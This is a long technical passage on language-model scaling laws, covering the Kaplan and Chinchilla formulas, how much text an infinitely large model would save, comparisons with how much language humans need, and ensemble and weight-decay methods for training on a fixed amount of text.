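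The formula is also least reliable where data are scarcest. It fitted poorly when the dataset shrank to about 20 million tokens, which a model could get through in 40 training steps. Kaplan and colleagues hadn't tuned the techniques that stop a model from memorising a small dataset, and they warned that better techniques might change the results. They also had no theory to explain the laws. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a leading hypothesis is that the exponents reflect the statistical structure of the data as well as the learning method. If so, exponents measured on web pages may not apply to a technical library.

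The idea of linking model size and data has held up fairly well. The formula from the work on the Chinchilla model, which largely replaced the 2020 one, adds a term for size to a separate term for data. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) compared it with a version that restores the link. On the paper's own training runs, the linked version cut the average error in predicting the largest models' loss from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another set of runs it was only slightly better for the largest models, and on the original Chinchilla runs the two did about equally well.

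### Text unlike the training data

An AI trained only on technical material would have to apply what it learned to a subject it had never studied. Kaplan and colleagues ran a much milder test of this ability. They trained models only on WebText2 and measured their loss on Wikipedia, two collections of books and a general crawl of the web. As the models grew, their loss on these texts fell along with their loss on WebText2 but stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. The gap grew very slightly with model size.

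They also found that loss on the other texts depended almost entirely on loss on WebText2, whether a model was large and stopped training early or was smaller and trained for longer. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found the same with mathematics problems. They trained models on problems up to difficulty level 10 and tested them on problems up to level 19. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well.

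This is modest evidence against the idea that size itself improves a model's ability to generalize beyond its training data. In these tests, larger models generalized better only because they had learned their training data better.

The constant gap is harder to interpret. Some of it may exist because books are less predictable than web pages, in which case even a perfect predictor would show a gap. All these texts also describe people, so moving from web pages to novels is a far smaller step than moving from circuit diagrams to human motives. The regularity doesn't hold for all ordinary text, either. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, found a power law on a collection of older books but results far off the trend on many other datasets, notably one of summaries.

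### Two laws that cannot both hold

The 2020 laws contradict each other if extended far enough. For every tenfold increase in computing power, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model about 5.4 times larger but training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Their law for computing power predicts that this will lower the loss by 11%. But under their data law, 1.8 times as many tokens can lower it by only about 5.5%, however large the model. With enough computing power, the predicted loss therefore falls below the minimum that the data law allows for that number of tokens.

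They estimated that the two predictions would meet at about 10,000 petaflop-days. (A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.) The model would then have about a trillion parameters, train on about a trillion tokens of text and reach a loss of about 1.7 nats. They suggested that this might be the point where transformers have extracted all the reliable information in natural language, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the irreducible loss of text.

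If that were right, it would support the premise that making models larger leads to near-ideal inference, at least for predicting text. But Kaplan and colleagues said that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Using the rounded constants in their equations moves the meeting point to about 100,000 petaflop-days and the loss there to about 1.5.

Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction with small images and proposed a less dramatic explanation. A small model learns only part of what it could from a piece of data the first time it trains on it. A larger model learns more, so it makes sense to use extra computing power to increase model size. Once a model learns nearly everything it can from one pass over the data, making it larger helps little. Further progress then requires new data and slows to the rate that the data law allows. In support of this, they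 showed that the learning curves of larger models came steadily closer to the data law, for images and, with some estimation, for language.

Kaplan and colleagues measured the data law by training a transformer of about 700 million parameters with the methods of 2020. A model that reaches that line has learned in one pass what a similar model would have learned in many. This doesn't show that the model is close to ideal, because the law is not a limit on what anyone could infer from a given amount of text. An ideal learner might learn far more from the same text, and the experiment doesn't measure how much.

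Performance kept improving in later models larger than those Kaplan and colleagues had tested. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, found that the trend continued over another hundredfold increase in computing power with little or no departure. However, the largest Gopher model fell short of the trend. Its developers thought that either the model had trained on too little text or the power law was starting to fail.

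Too little text now looks like the better explanation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) calculated that Gopher's compute budget would have been better used on a model a quarter of the size trained on four times as much text. The resulting model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and outperformed Gopher. Figures in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) put Chinchilla's training compute at about 6,800 petaflop-days, close to the predicted breaking point. Under the 2020 plan, that compute would have gone to a model of roughly 800 billion parameters trained on far less text.

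The 2020 plan was wrong about how fast data should grow. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the error to leaving vocabulary parameters out of the count, which distorts the results for small models, where those parameters are a large share of the total. Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 plan and then removed the discrepancy by counting the computation in the model's last layer, shortening the warm-up period at the start of training, and tuning the training settings separately for each model size.

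After these corrections, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computing power requires about 3.2 times as much text. Under the 2020 data law, that much text can lower the loss by about 10%, close to the 11% that the computing law predicts. The two laws now hardly conflict, so the contradiction came mostly from the faulty plan and is little evidence about the limits of language.

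The figure of 1.7 seems to have held up better, since Pearce and Song list two fits to the Chinchilla runs that put the irreducible loss at 1.69 and 1.82. But these estimates depend on the choice of formula. For their own runs, Videau and colleagues got 1.75 with the Chinchilla formula and 1.14 with their own. For another set of runs, the same change of formula lowered the estimate from 0.45 to 0.03. They don't conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable, because none of their models was large enough for its loss to level off, and so the data can't separate a permanent floor from a part of the loss that is still falling very slowly. Until someone can separate the two, these curves don't reliably measure how far a language model is from predicting text perfectly.

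### What average loss leaves out

An inference about human eyesight that lowers the loss by one nat on one token in a million lowers the average loss by only a millionth of a nat. Random variation would hide that change. Kaplan and colleagues found that two runs of the same model with different random starting points differ in loss by about 0.02 nats, which is 20,000 times larger.

WebText2 would be a weak test of such inferences because its pages are full of people describing themselves, which gives a model direct and repeated evidence about human beings. A large model needs fewer pages to learn from that evidence, but this doesn't establish that it could infer the same facts from units of measurement and cabin pressures.

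Small reductions in loss may still matter. Henighan and colleagues took models trained to predict images pixel by pixel and retrained them to recognise what the images showed. Recognition kept improving with model size even after the loss on pixels had almost levelled off. They concluded that a lot of meaningful information lies in the last small reductions before loss reaches its floor. Likewise, a model trained on technical text could learn much more about the people who wrote it while its average loss barely fell.

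Engineers who train large models now tend to treat scaling laws as descriptions of a particular dataset. A model learns the common patterns in its data first, and more parameters or more text let it learn rarer ones. Which abilities come early depends on the data. A model trained on raw web pages learns a good deal about celebrity gossip and forum etiquette before it learns much advanced mathematics, so developers who want a model that is good at mathematics collect mathematical text instead of waiting for a lower loss on the whole web.

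A purely technical dataset would reverse that order. Mathematics would be near the top of the list, and most facts about people would be far down it or missing. Base ten would still come early, but any hint about how engineers respond to flattery would come very late. The 2020 curves give good reason to expect a larger model trained on the same text to get further down such a list, but we can't tell from them how large it would have to be to reach a given item.

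## The infinite-parameter calculation and the comparison with human learners

The 2020 learning curves show that larger models need less text to reach a given loss, but not how large the saving can get. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that even a model with infinitely many parameters would need about a tenth of the text that a well-balanced model needs now, whereas people learn from thousands to millions of times less. The tenfold limit follows in a few lines of algebra from a formula published with the Chinchilla model, but the comparison with people is much less certain.

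### The Chinchilla formula

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues that introduced Chinchilla, describes the final loss of more than 400 training runs with three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is again the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. The size term, A / N^a, is the extra loss that a transformer with N parameters would have even after perfect training. The data term, B / D^b, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and the fitted exponents were about a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

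A model is compute-optimal if its size and data give the lowest loss for its computing budget. The 2020 advice favoured increasing model size over data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Engineers usually lower it towards the end of a run. The 2020 experiments used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, so a model stopped early missed the final, smaller steps, and training on less text looked worse than it was. Under the new advice, a model needs about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 billion tokens for a billion parameters and 21 trillion for a trillion.

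### Letting the model grow without limit

Start with a compute-optimal model. Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger must make do with about 1% less text. The balance is right when those two changes cancel out, which happens when

a × (A / N^a) = b × (B / D^b)

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, or 0.82 times with the published exponents.

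Now let N go to infinity. The size term vanishes, so the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before the loss is back where it started. Since the data term is proportional to 1 / D^b, the amount of text can shrink by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5, which Patel evidently rounded up to ten.

The answer doesn't depend on N, D, A or B, so the maximum saving is the same for a compute-optimal model with a million parameters as for one with a trillion. Developers who increase size and data together therefore never use up the saving. Each new generation still needs 8.5 times as much text as an infinitely large model would need to match it.

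The starting point does matter if the model is not compute-optimal, which is how the 2020 formula could give a multiplier as high as 88. Developers often train small models on far more text than is optimal, because small models are cheap to run. These models gain more from added size, but much of that gain only makes up for the model having been too small for its data.

### A corrected fit

The published exponents were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 245 of the runs from a chart in the original paper by reading each model's loss off the colour of its dot. Refitting the formula to 240 of them gave a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, with an irreducible loss of 1.82.

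They found two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which throws the data term off by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, their fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, and the smaller numbers made it stop before finding the best fit. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's other two methods and the 20 used for Chinchilla. The refit gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested the original analysis against disturbances and found that its practical advice still held.

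With the new exponents the ceiling falls to 7.1. Moving either exponent by its standard error of 0.02 keeps it between 6.6 and 7.8. For a model k times larger instead of infinitely large, the saving is

(1 + (b/a) × (1 − k^(−a)))^(1/b)

| Size compared with a compute-optimal model | Times less text, original exponents | Times less text, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 100 times larger | 6.0 | 5.3 |
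| 1,000 times larger | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Infinitely large | 8.5 | 7.1 |

About half of the possible reduction in training data comes from the first tenfold increase in model size. Under the refit, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens give a size term of 0.081 nats, a data term of 0.075 and a loss of about 1.97. An infinitely large model has no size term, so it could reach the same loss with a data term of 0.157, which requires about 190 billion tokens. This is 7.4 times fewer than Chinchilla used, slightly more than the ceiling because Chinchilla is slightly off the optimum.

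### Does the ceiling survive its assumptions?

The formula adds the size and data terms together, so extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much text the model is trained on. Videau and colleagues estimated this benefit directly and found that it changes with the amount of data everywhere in their grid of runs. Their own formula raises the sum of the two terms to a power before adding E.

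The formula for the ceiling, (1 + b/a)^(1/b), still applies, because two models have the same loss whenever their sums match, whatever power the sum is raised to, and the condition for a compute-optimal model stays the same. Only the fitted exponents differ. With the new exponents, the ceiling is 7.7 for one set of runs and 2.7 for another, compared with about 14 and 8 from additive fits to the same two sets. The same calculation gives 2.4 for the 2020 formula. Patel is right that different constants would not change the nature of the result.

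The calculation is less reliable when it applies the formula to very large models trained on very little text. A compute-optimal model has about 20 tokens per parameter. A model ten times larger that trains on 3.5 times less text has about 0.6, and one a hundred times larger has about 0.04. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. Some of the larger models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar computing budgets, and it is unclear why. Every row of the table after the first is in this range, where the formula has already failed, apparently by predicting losses that were too low. With the same training methods, the real saving could be smaller than the table suggests.

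With other methods it could be larger. The Chinchilla runs never repeated any text, because the dataset was bigger than any run needed. An engineer who was short of text would train on it many times, try to stop the model from memorising it, and perhaps average the predictions of several models. The formula doesn't cover these methods, which have produced substantial gains in experiments on fixed amounts of text. A reply in the forum discussion *Scaling Hypothesis 2: Are Humans Just More Over-Parameterized?* objects more broadly that Chinchilla's curves describe one design of transformer, trained to make the best use of computing power, and so give at most a "loose lower bound" on how efficient some other way of training could be. On this view, Patel's argument is like concluding from the poor scaling of an older type of network that today's models are impossible.

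I find no good answer to that objection in the formula itself.

 A fit to one family of training runs can't rule out a better family.

Equal loss may also be the wrong basis for comparing models with people. One of Patel's readers pointed out that people would do far worse than language models at predicting the next token, so nobody has measured the two at the same loss. Another noted that a small drop in loss can bring a large gain in ability, possibly including the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which is arguably the fairer comparison with human learning.

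The formula counts against the expectation that size alone will produce an ideal inducer. If an infinitely large model loses an extra B / D^b nats on each new token, its total extra loss grows without limit as the text gets longer. Under the refit, the total over Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens is about 1.7 × 10¹¹ nats. An ideal inducer's total extra loss is at most about 0.69 nats for each bit needed to describe the process that produces the text. So if 30 gigabytes are enough to describe that process, the infinitely large transformer falls short of the ideal. Nobody knows how long the description is, and it could be far longer, since text reports a huge number of separate facts. But for any fixed description, the transformer's total would exceed the ideal inducer's given enough text, because the ideal inducer's total is finite.

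### How much language people need

Estimates of how much language a person takes in agree fairly well. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives 30 to 40 million words as a rough upper limit by age three. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 50 to 200 million by age 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million by college age. Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour and gets about 200 million tokens by adulthood.

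He compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train the leading models, and calls the difference close to a millionfold. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure and 100 trillion is 500,000 times, so a million is at the top of his range. The ratio also compares total consumption rather than what each learner needs for a particular skill. A leading model learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from its trillions of tokens, which is a wider range than any person learns.

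Grammar allows a closer comparison between children and language models. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Language models learn a lot of grammar from fewer than 10 million words, and increasing that from 10 to 100 million helps less than one might expect. Yet models trained on less than 100 million words hardly beat chance at forming questions, whatever text they were trained on. *Baby Scale* (2026) similarly reports that models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months of age made acceptable progress on grammar but did less well on meaning and knowledge of the world.

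These results make a single ratio hard to defend. *Reading Without a Reader* puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude, because a model with 160 million parameters reached 74% on a grammar test after 300 billion tokens. But that was the length of the whole training run, not the minimum needed to reach that score, and the paper treats the comparison as illustrative. The gap may be small for easy grammar, but for forming questions, more text of the same kind doesn't seem to close it, at least below 100 million words.

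Frank also found that the curves differ in shape. Children learn more from each additional word of input as they hear more, while language models get constant proportional returns, even when they train on speech addressed to children. If this holds up, a child's advantage lies partly in getting better at learning, so no single multiplier describes it.

### Can prior knowledge, senses and computation explain the gap?

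Samuel Knoche argued on the forum LessWrong in 2026 that most of the gap disappears under a fairer comparison, mainly because a person never starts from nothing. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent about 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, while an untrained network has to learn all that along with the driving.

Patel had anticipated this, and says that even counting those 16 years, the teenager needs a thousand to ten thousand times less experience than self-driving cars. That is plausible. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its software, which at 30 miles an hour is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as many. Knoche answers that the car's network is tiny. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion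 parameters at most, which is thousands of times fewer than the connections in a human brain.

Evolution might supply the rest of the head start, but Patel doubts that the genome is large enough to hold it. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, compared with terabytes for the largest models. (At two bits for each of roughly 3 billion base pairs, it is nearer 750 megabytes, which helps his case.) But size in bytes isn't decisive, because a short program can still guide a learner. In one experiment that Knoche describes, researchers first trained a language model on patterns from cellular automata, which contain no words. The model then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, so a compact head start does help, though by far less than a factor of a thousand.

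Another candidate is sensory data. Knoche estimates that the eyes send a child's brain about 300 terabytes by the age of 12. A training set of 40 trillion tokens contains about 20 terabytes, so on this count the child has had 15 times as much data as the model. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, objected that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. Patel makes the same argument. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, adds that most sensory data are redundant, so someone who looks at a screen for an hour takes in many bits but very little new information. I think the argument from sensory data is the weakest part of Knoche's case.

 

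Knoche's strongest examples are systems that learn a model of their surroundings and practise inside it. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program, spends the equivalent of two hours on each of 26 Atari games and plans ahead with the model it has learned. Its median score is 1.29 times the human baseline. It beats people on 15 games but does very badly on some others, mostly those that reward long exploration. Knoche expects similar methods to make language models more sample-efficient but also to require a great deal of computation, which EfficientZero V2 uses to make up for scarce experience.

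Byrnes thinks imagined practice should be included in the count. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, played 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from a hundred real games and simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. A person who replays a chess game from memory has to stop attending to the world, and has only one lifetime for both.

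His central objection is that if prior experience explained the gap, an engineer could take a known learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds with videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. That would have been far easier than what the self-driving companies did, and nobody has done it. Knoche concedes that a few ideas are still missing but expects them to resemble existing ones. He gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with some ordinary refinements and about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person.

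Two years of driving is still hundreds of times more than a teenager's practice, so even Knoche's forecast leaves a gap in the last stage of learning. He and Byrnes disagree about whether closing that gap takes more computation or a different algorithm. Byrnes suspects that a better algorithm could train a human-level system on a single gaming graphics card, which would mean that sample efficiency has little to do with model size.

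### A brain-sized network with a child's reading list

Size could still be the explanation if current training methods waste it. Patel estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and the leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse counts as one parameter, which is a very rough equivalence, the brain is 20 times larger. Under the refitted formula, a model 20 times larger than a compute-optimal one still needs about a quarter as much text.

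Gwern proposes a training method that would not follow the formula. It would train a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words, using very high learning rates and strong regularisation (penalties that discourage memorising). The proposal draws on an effect called grokking. A small network learning arithmetic first memorises its examples and fails on new ones. After much more training, it sometimes switches to a general method that works on both. Gwern suspects that today's language models memorise instead of learning general methods because their training makes memorising easy, and that people generalise better partly because they can't retain as much.

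The refitted formula predicts a loss of about 4.1 for 100 trillion parameters and 100 million words, compared with Chinchilla's 1.97. The proposal therefore relies on the formula no longer applying under a different kind of training. Gwern calls it speculative and reports no full-scale trial. The proposal does draw attention to the fact that nobody knows at what size language models stop becoming more sample-efficient, or whether better regularisation would raise that size.

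### What human learners prove

Human learners show that it is physically possible to learn better than today's models do, at least for some skills. A five-year-old forms questions correctly after hearing an amount of language that leaves current models close to chance. The child's advantage has some physical basis, which engineers may eventually reproduce. The ceiling of 7.1 limits only what one training method gains from size, not what researchers can gain by finding a different method.

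People are far from ideal learners, so they don't show that near-ideal learners are possible. Gwern notes that Americans handle pennies for years and still can't say which way Lincoln faces. An ideal inducer would learn this from the first clear look. People seem to be good at picking up what is useful from little data and letting most of the rest go, rather than at extracting everything the data support. A system that learned as people do might grasp physics very quickly from a small library and still overlook the odd unit of measurement that hints at the human eye.

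The human head start also matters for an AI trained only on technical material. An engineer who reads a cabin-pressure limit can picture the passengers because the engineer has lungs and has sat on a plane. If much of people's efficiency comes from that kind of prior knowledge, their efficiency is poor evidence that a system without it could infer the passengers from the same number. If it comes from a better learning algorithm, a developer who found the algorithm could apply it to a technical library, and the system might learn much more about people from that library than any current model would. In that case, designers who rely on an AI's ignorance of people can't treat a factor of seven as a safety margin.

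## Training on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power

The ceiling of about seven from the Chinchilla formula doesn't apply to methods that reuse the same text. If the amount of text stays fixed while everything else grows, any fall in loss must come from learning more from the same text. Ordinary scaling experiments can't isolate this effect because they usually use a bigger budget to increase both the amount of text and the size of the model.

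The setting is also becoming realistic because the computing power used to train language models is growing about fourfold a year, while web text is growing only about 3% a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

### Passing over the same text again

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text for up to about four passes (epochs) is nearly as useful as training on fresh text, and that each further pass helps less. In their formula, repeated text counts as a smaller amount of fresh text, so another pass always helps at least a little.

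Real models eventually get worse. They overfit, which means that their loss on the training text keeps falling while their loss on unseen text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged this and left most of their overfitted runs out of the fit. A formula in Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, adds a penalty for it:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (UR)^β + P × (R − 1)^δ × (N / U^γ)^κ

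Here U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of epochs and N the number of parameters, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The last term is zero for a single epoch, grows with more epochs or a larger model, and shrinks with more unique text. Large models are therefore the quickest to overfit when text is scarce, although they learned fastest from fresh text in the 2020 experiments.

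The usual remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the data repeatedly push it away from zero, and this makes it harder for the model to store quirks that appear in only one or two sentences. Most developers set weight decay to 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to 1.0 reduced the penalty's coefficient, P, by about 70%.

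### Three recipes for 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues started with 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood. In their standard recipe, they kept weight decay at 0.1 and tuned the number of epochs, the learning rate and model size. Making the model ten times larger improved the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.

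They then tuned weight decay as well, separately for each model size. They changed one setting at a time by a fixed step and stopped only when no single change helped. The best weight decay rose from 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters to 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. For the model with 300 million parameters, it was 1.6, which at the highest learning rate shrinks each parameter by about 0.5% per step instead of 0.03%. With these settings larger models always did better, and the losses fitted a simple curve:

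L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters

The exponent of 1.02 is three times the Chinchilla exponent for size, so the loss of these models approaches its limit much faster as parameters are added. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss is already within 0.04 nats of the limit, and no further increase in size can lower it by more than that. With a fixed 200 million tokens, adding parameters therefore makes little difference beyond a size that many laptops can run.

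An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text, got past this limit. Kim and colleagues varied only the models' random starting parameters and the order of the text. The part of the loss that an ensemble can remove shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of models, so two models give about half the possible benefit and five give about four fifths. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 that a single model of unlimited size would reach.

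Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li have a theory of why averaging separately trained models helps. Several features of the data may each be enough to make a good prediction. A single model tends to rely on whichever it learns first, but separate models rely on different ones, so their average uses them all. Consistent with this, the best ensemble members were trained for twice as many epochs as the best single model, usually with half the weight decay. Each was somewhat overfitted, but their errors differed and partly cancelled out.

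Finally, Kim and colleagues estimated that the loss would be 3.17 if both the number of members and the size of each grew without limit. They converted these results into data-efficiency multipliers by calculating how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe | Multiplier at the extrapolated limit | Multiplier for the largest system trained |
|---|---|---|
| One model with tuned weight decay | 2.29 (loss 3.43) | 2.09 (1.4 billion parameters) |
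| Ensemble | 5.17 (loss 3.17) | 3.75 (five models of 1.4 billion parameters) |

The figures in the right-hand column come from existing systems. The 2.29 figure comes from a curve fitted to four model sizes. The 5.17 figure is less certain because it comes from fitting a curve to the limits of other curves. When Kim and colleagues repeated the single-model fit with different random seeds, the limit changed by at most 0.02 nats. They didn't test the two-stage fit this way, and they advise readers to treat the limits as rough estimates.

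### More learning without more text

A single model can keep most of the ensemble's advantage. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size and 3.32 for the full ensemble, so it kept 83% of the improvement with an eighth of the parameters.

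Text generated by a single model could help train a better model of the same design. The first model had a loss of 3.71, and a new model trained on equal parts of its generated text and the original text reached 3.44. A new model trained only on the generated text reached 4.07, which was worse than the first model.

The generated text can't contain information about the world that was missing from the 200 million tokens, because of the data processing inequality. The original training had left much of that information unused. This is a reason for caution about systems trained on technical material. Even if a developer finds that a model has failed to pick up a hint in its training text, another training method might extract the hint from the same text.

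In one test, Kim and colleagues took a language model with 3 billion parameters, already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models, using 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a model trained on 73 billion tokens with mostly standard settings averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of that gain reflects a weak baseline, because the standard settings were poor for a small dataset. Using smaller batches, so that the model updated its parameters more often, raised a single model's score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

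### A constant multiplier or a steeper curve

Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a data law of the form E + A / D^α to each recipe. The exponents α all fell between 0.23 and 0.24 and the irreducible losses E between 1.89 and 1.96, so the recipes differed mainly in the constant A.

This matters more for the question of near-ideal reasoning than the size of any multiplier. Suppose a standard recipe has the constant A₁, a better recipe has the smaller constant A₂, and they share E and α. To match the better recipe, the standard one needs

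(A₁ / A₂)^(1/α)

times as much text. The amount of text has dropped out, so the better recipe is worth the same multiple for a small library as for the whole web. On a chart with logarithmic scales, its curve (measured from the irreducible loss) runs parallel to the old one.

A larger exponent would make the curve steeper. If a new training method had an exponent of 0.30 instead of 0.235, its multiplier would nearly double with every tenfold increase in text. A multiplier of 5 at 200 million tokens would become about 120 at 20 trillion. The method's advantage over current ones would keep growing with more text, whereas a constant multiplier gives a one-off gain.

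The evidence that the multiplier stays constant is suggestive but limited. Each data law fits three parameters to only four points, and for the ensembles every point is itself an extrapolation. To match the ensembles' limit at 400 million tokens, the standard recipe would need about 2 billion, which is outside its measured range. Even the small difference between exponents of 0.23 and 0.24 would change the multiplier by a factor of about 1.6 over a 100,000-fold increase in text. The results rule out a dramatic steepening within the range tested, but a modest one could easily go undetected.

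### What fivefold and tenfold are worth

With an exponent of 0.235, a fivefold multiplier removes about 31% of the reducible loss and a tenfold multiplier about 42%. Taking the irreducible loss as 1.92 and starting the standard recipe at its measured 3.75 gives these savings:

| Unique tokens | Loss with the standard recipe | Saved by a fivefold multiplier | Saved by a tenfold multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
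| 200 million | 3.75 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 1.6 billion | 3.04 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 1.4 trillion | 2.15 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

A model with a loss of 3.75 nats is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 43 equally likely tokens. The fivefold multiplier reduces this to 24 tokens, and the tenfold multiplier reduces it to 20. The last row uses as much text as Chinchilla, which is far outside the range of the experiments, but it shows that the same multiplier gives a smaller absolute improvement as the amount of text grows.

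Progress also gets harder. Halving the reducible loss would take a multiplier of about 19, and bringing a model trained on 200 million tokens within 0.1 nats of the irreducible loss would take a multiplier of more than 200,000.

That last figure depends heavily on where the irreducible loss lies. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on between 100 and 400 million tokens from the same web collection and fitted a different formula, in which the benefit of extra text depends on the size of the model. For an infinitely large model, they got

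L(U) = 0.306 + 2.249 / U^0.125, with U in billions of tokens

This formula's exponent is about half the one in Kim's data laws, and its irreducible loss is far lower. Yet the two give similar estimates at 200 million tokens. Under this formula, a fivefold multiplier lowers the loss by 0.50 nats and a tenfold one by 0.69, compared with 0.58 and 0.77 under Kim's laws. So researchers can estimate fairly well how much a multiplier would lower the loss near the data they have. The distance to perfect prediction again depends on the choice of formula. Kim's laws put the best ensembles about 1.25 nats above the minimum, and this formula implies a much larger gap.

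### From five to thirteen

The research company Q Labs turned the problem into a public contest called Slowrun, which gives every entrant the same 100 million tokens of web text, sets no limit on computing power and ranks methods by their loss on unseen text. Early entries improved data efficiency by factors of about 2.4 and then 5.5. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) announced a tenfold gain from an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, which matched what an ordinary model would achieve with a billion tokens.

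*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) then introduced a way to build such an ensemble with less computation. The method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate during a single training run. It saves a copy of the model each time the rate reaches its low point, and the next rise pushes the model towards a different solution. Later copies also learn to match the predictions of the copy before them. Finally, the method chooses each copy's weight by testing combinations on text that none of them trained on.

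| Method | Total epochs | Loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models, averaged | 256 | 3.048 | about 10 |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | about 12 |
| q0, longer training | 960 | 2.987 | about 12.9 |

q0 needed only about 56 epochs to match the eight separate models. But nearly four times as much training after the first 256 epochs raised the multiplier by only 7 or 8%. On three sets of test questions, the longest run's average accuracy corresponded to a multiplier of about 16. These figures aren't directly comparable with Kim's 5.17, because the two groups measured against different baselines.

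Mandal and colleagues present q0 as inspired by Solomonoff induction, but the resemblance is slight. Solomonoff induction averages over every computable explanation and favours short programs. In its main test, q0 averages at most 128 copies of one kind of network, and it favours combinations that predict well on held-out text. The copies are limited to explanations that the usual training method finds with this kind of network. If training never produces the idea that a cabin-pressure limit implies passengers with lungs, a better way of averaging the copies won't supply it.

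More computing power doesn't automatically lower the loss. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that with earlier training recipes and 100 million tokens of text, the predicted best loss stops falling at a modest computing budget and then rises. In their tests, the earlier recipe got no lower than 3.35. They fitted rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay to the amount of text, the model's size and the number of epochs, and added ensembles. With these changes and ten times the computing power, the loss fell below 3.20 and was still falling.

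Adjusting the settings without ensembles helped at first, but at large computing budgets the loss rose again, perhaps because the rules for choosing settings had to be extrapolated far beyond the runs used to fit them. In the full recipe, model size and the number of epochs level off, and nearly all the extra computing power goes into more ensemble members. This counts against the claim that size drives sample efficiency, because once the text is fixed, extra parameters help more when divided among separate models.

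### Attempts to change the exponent

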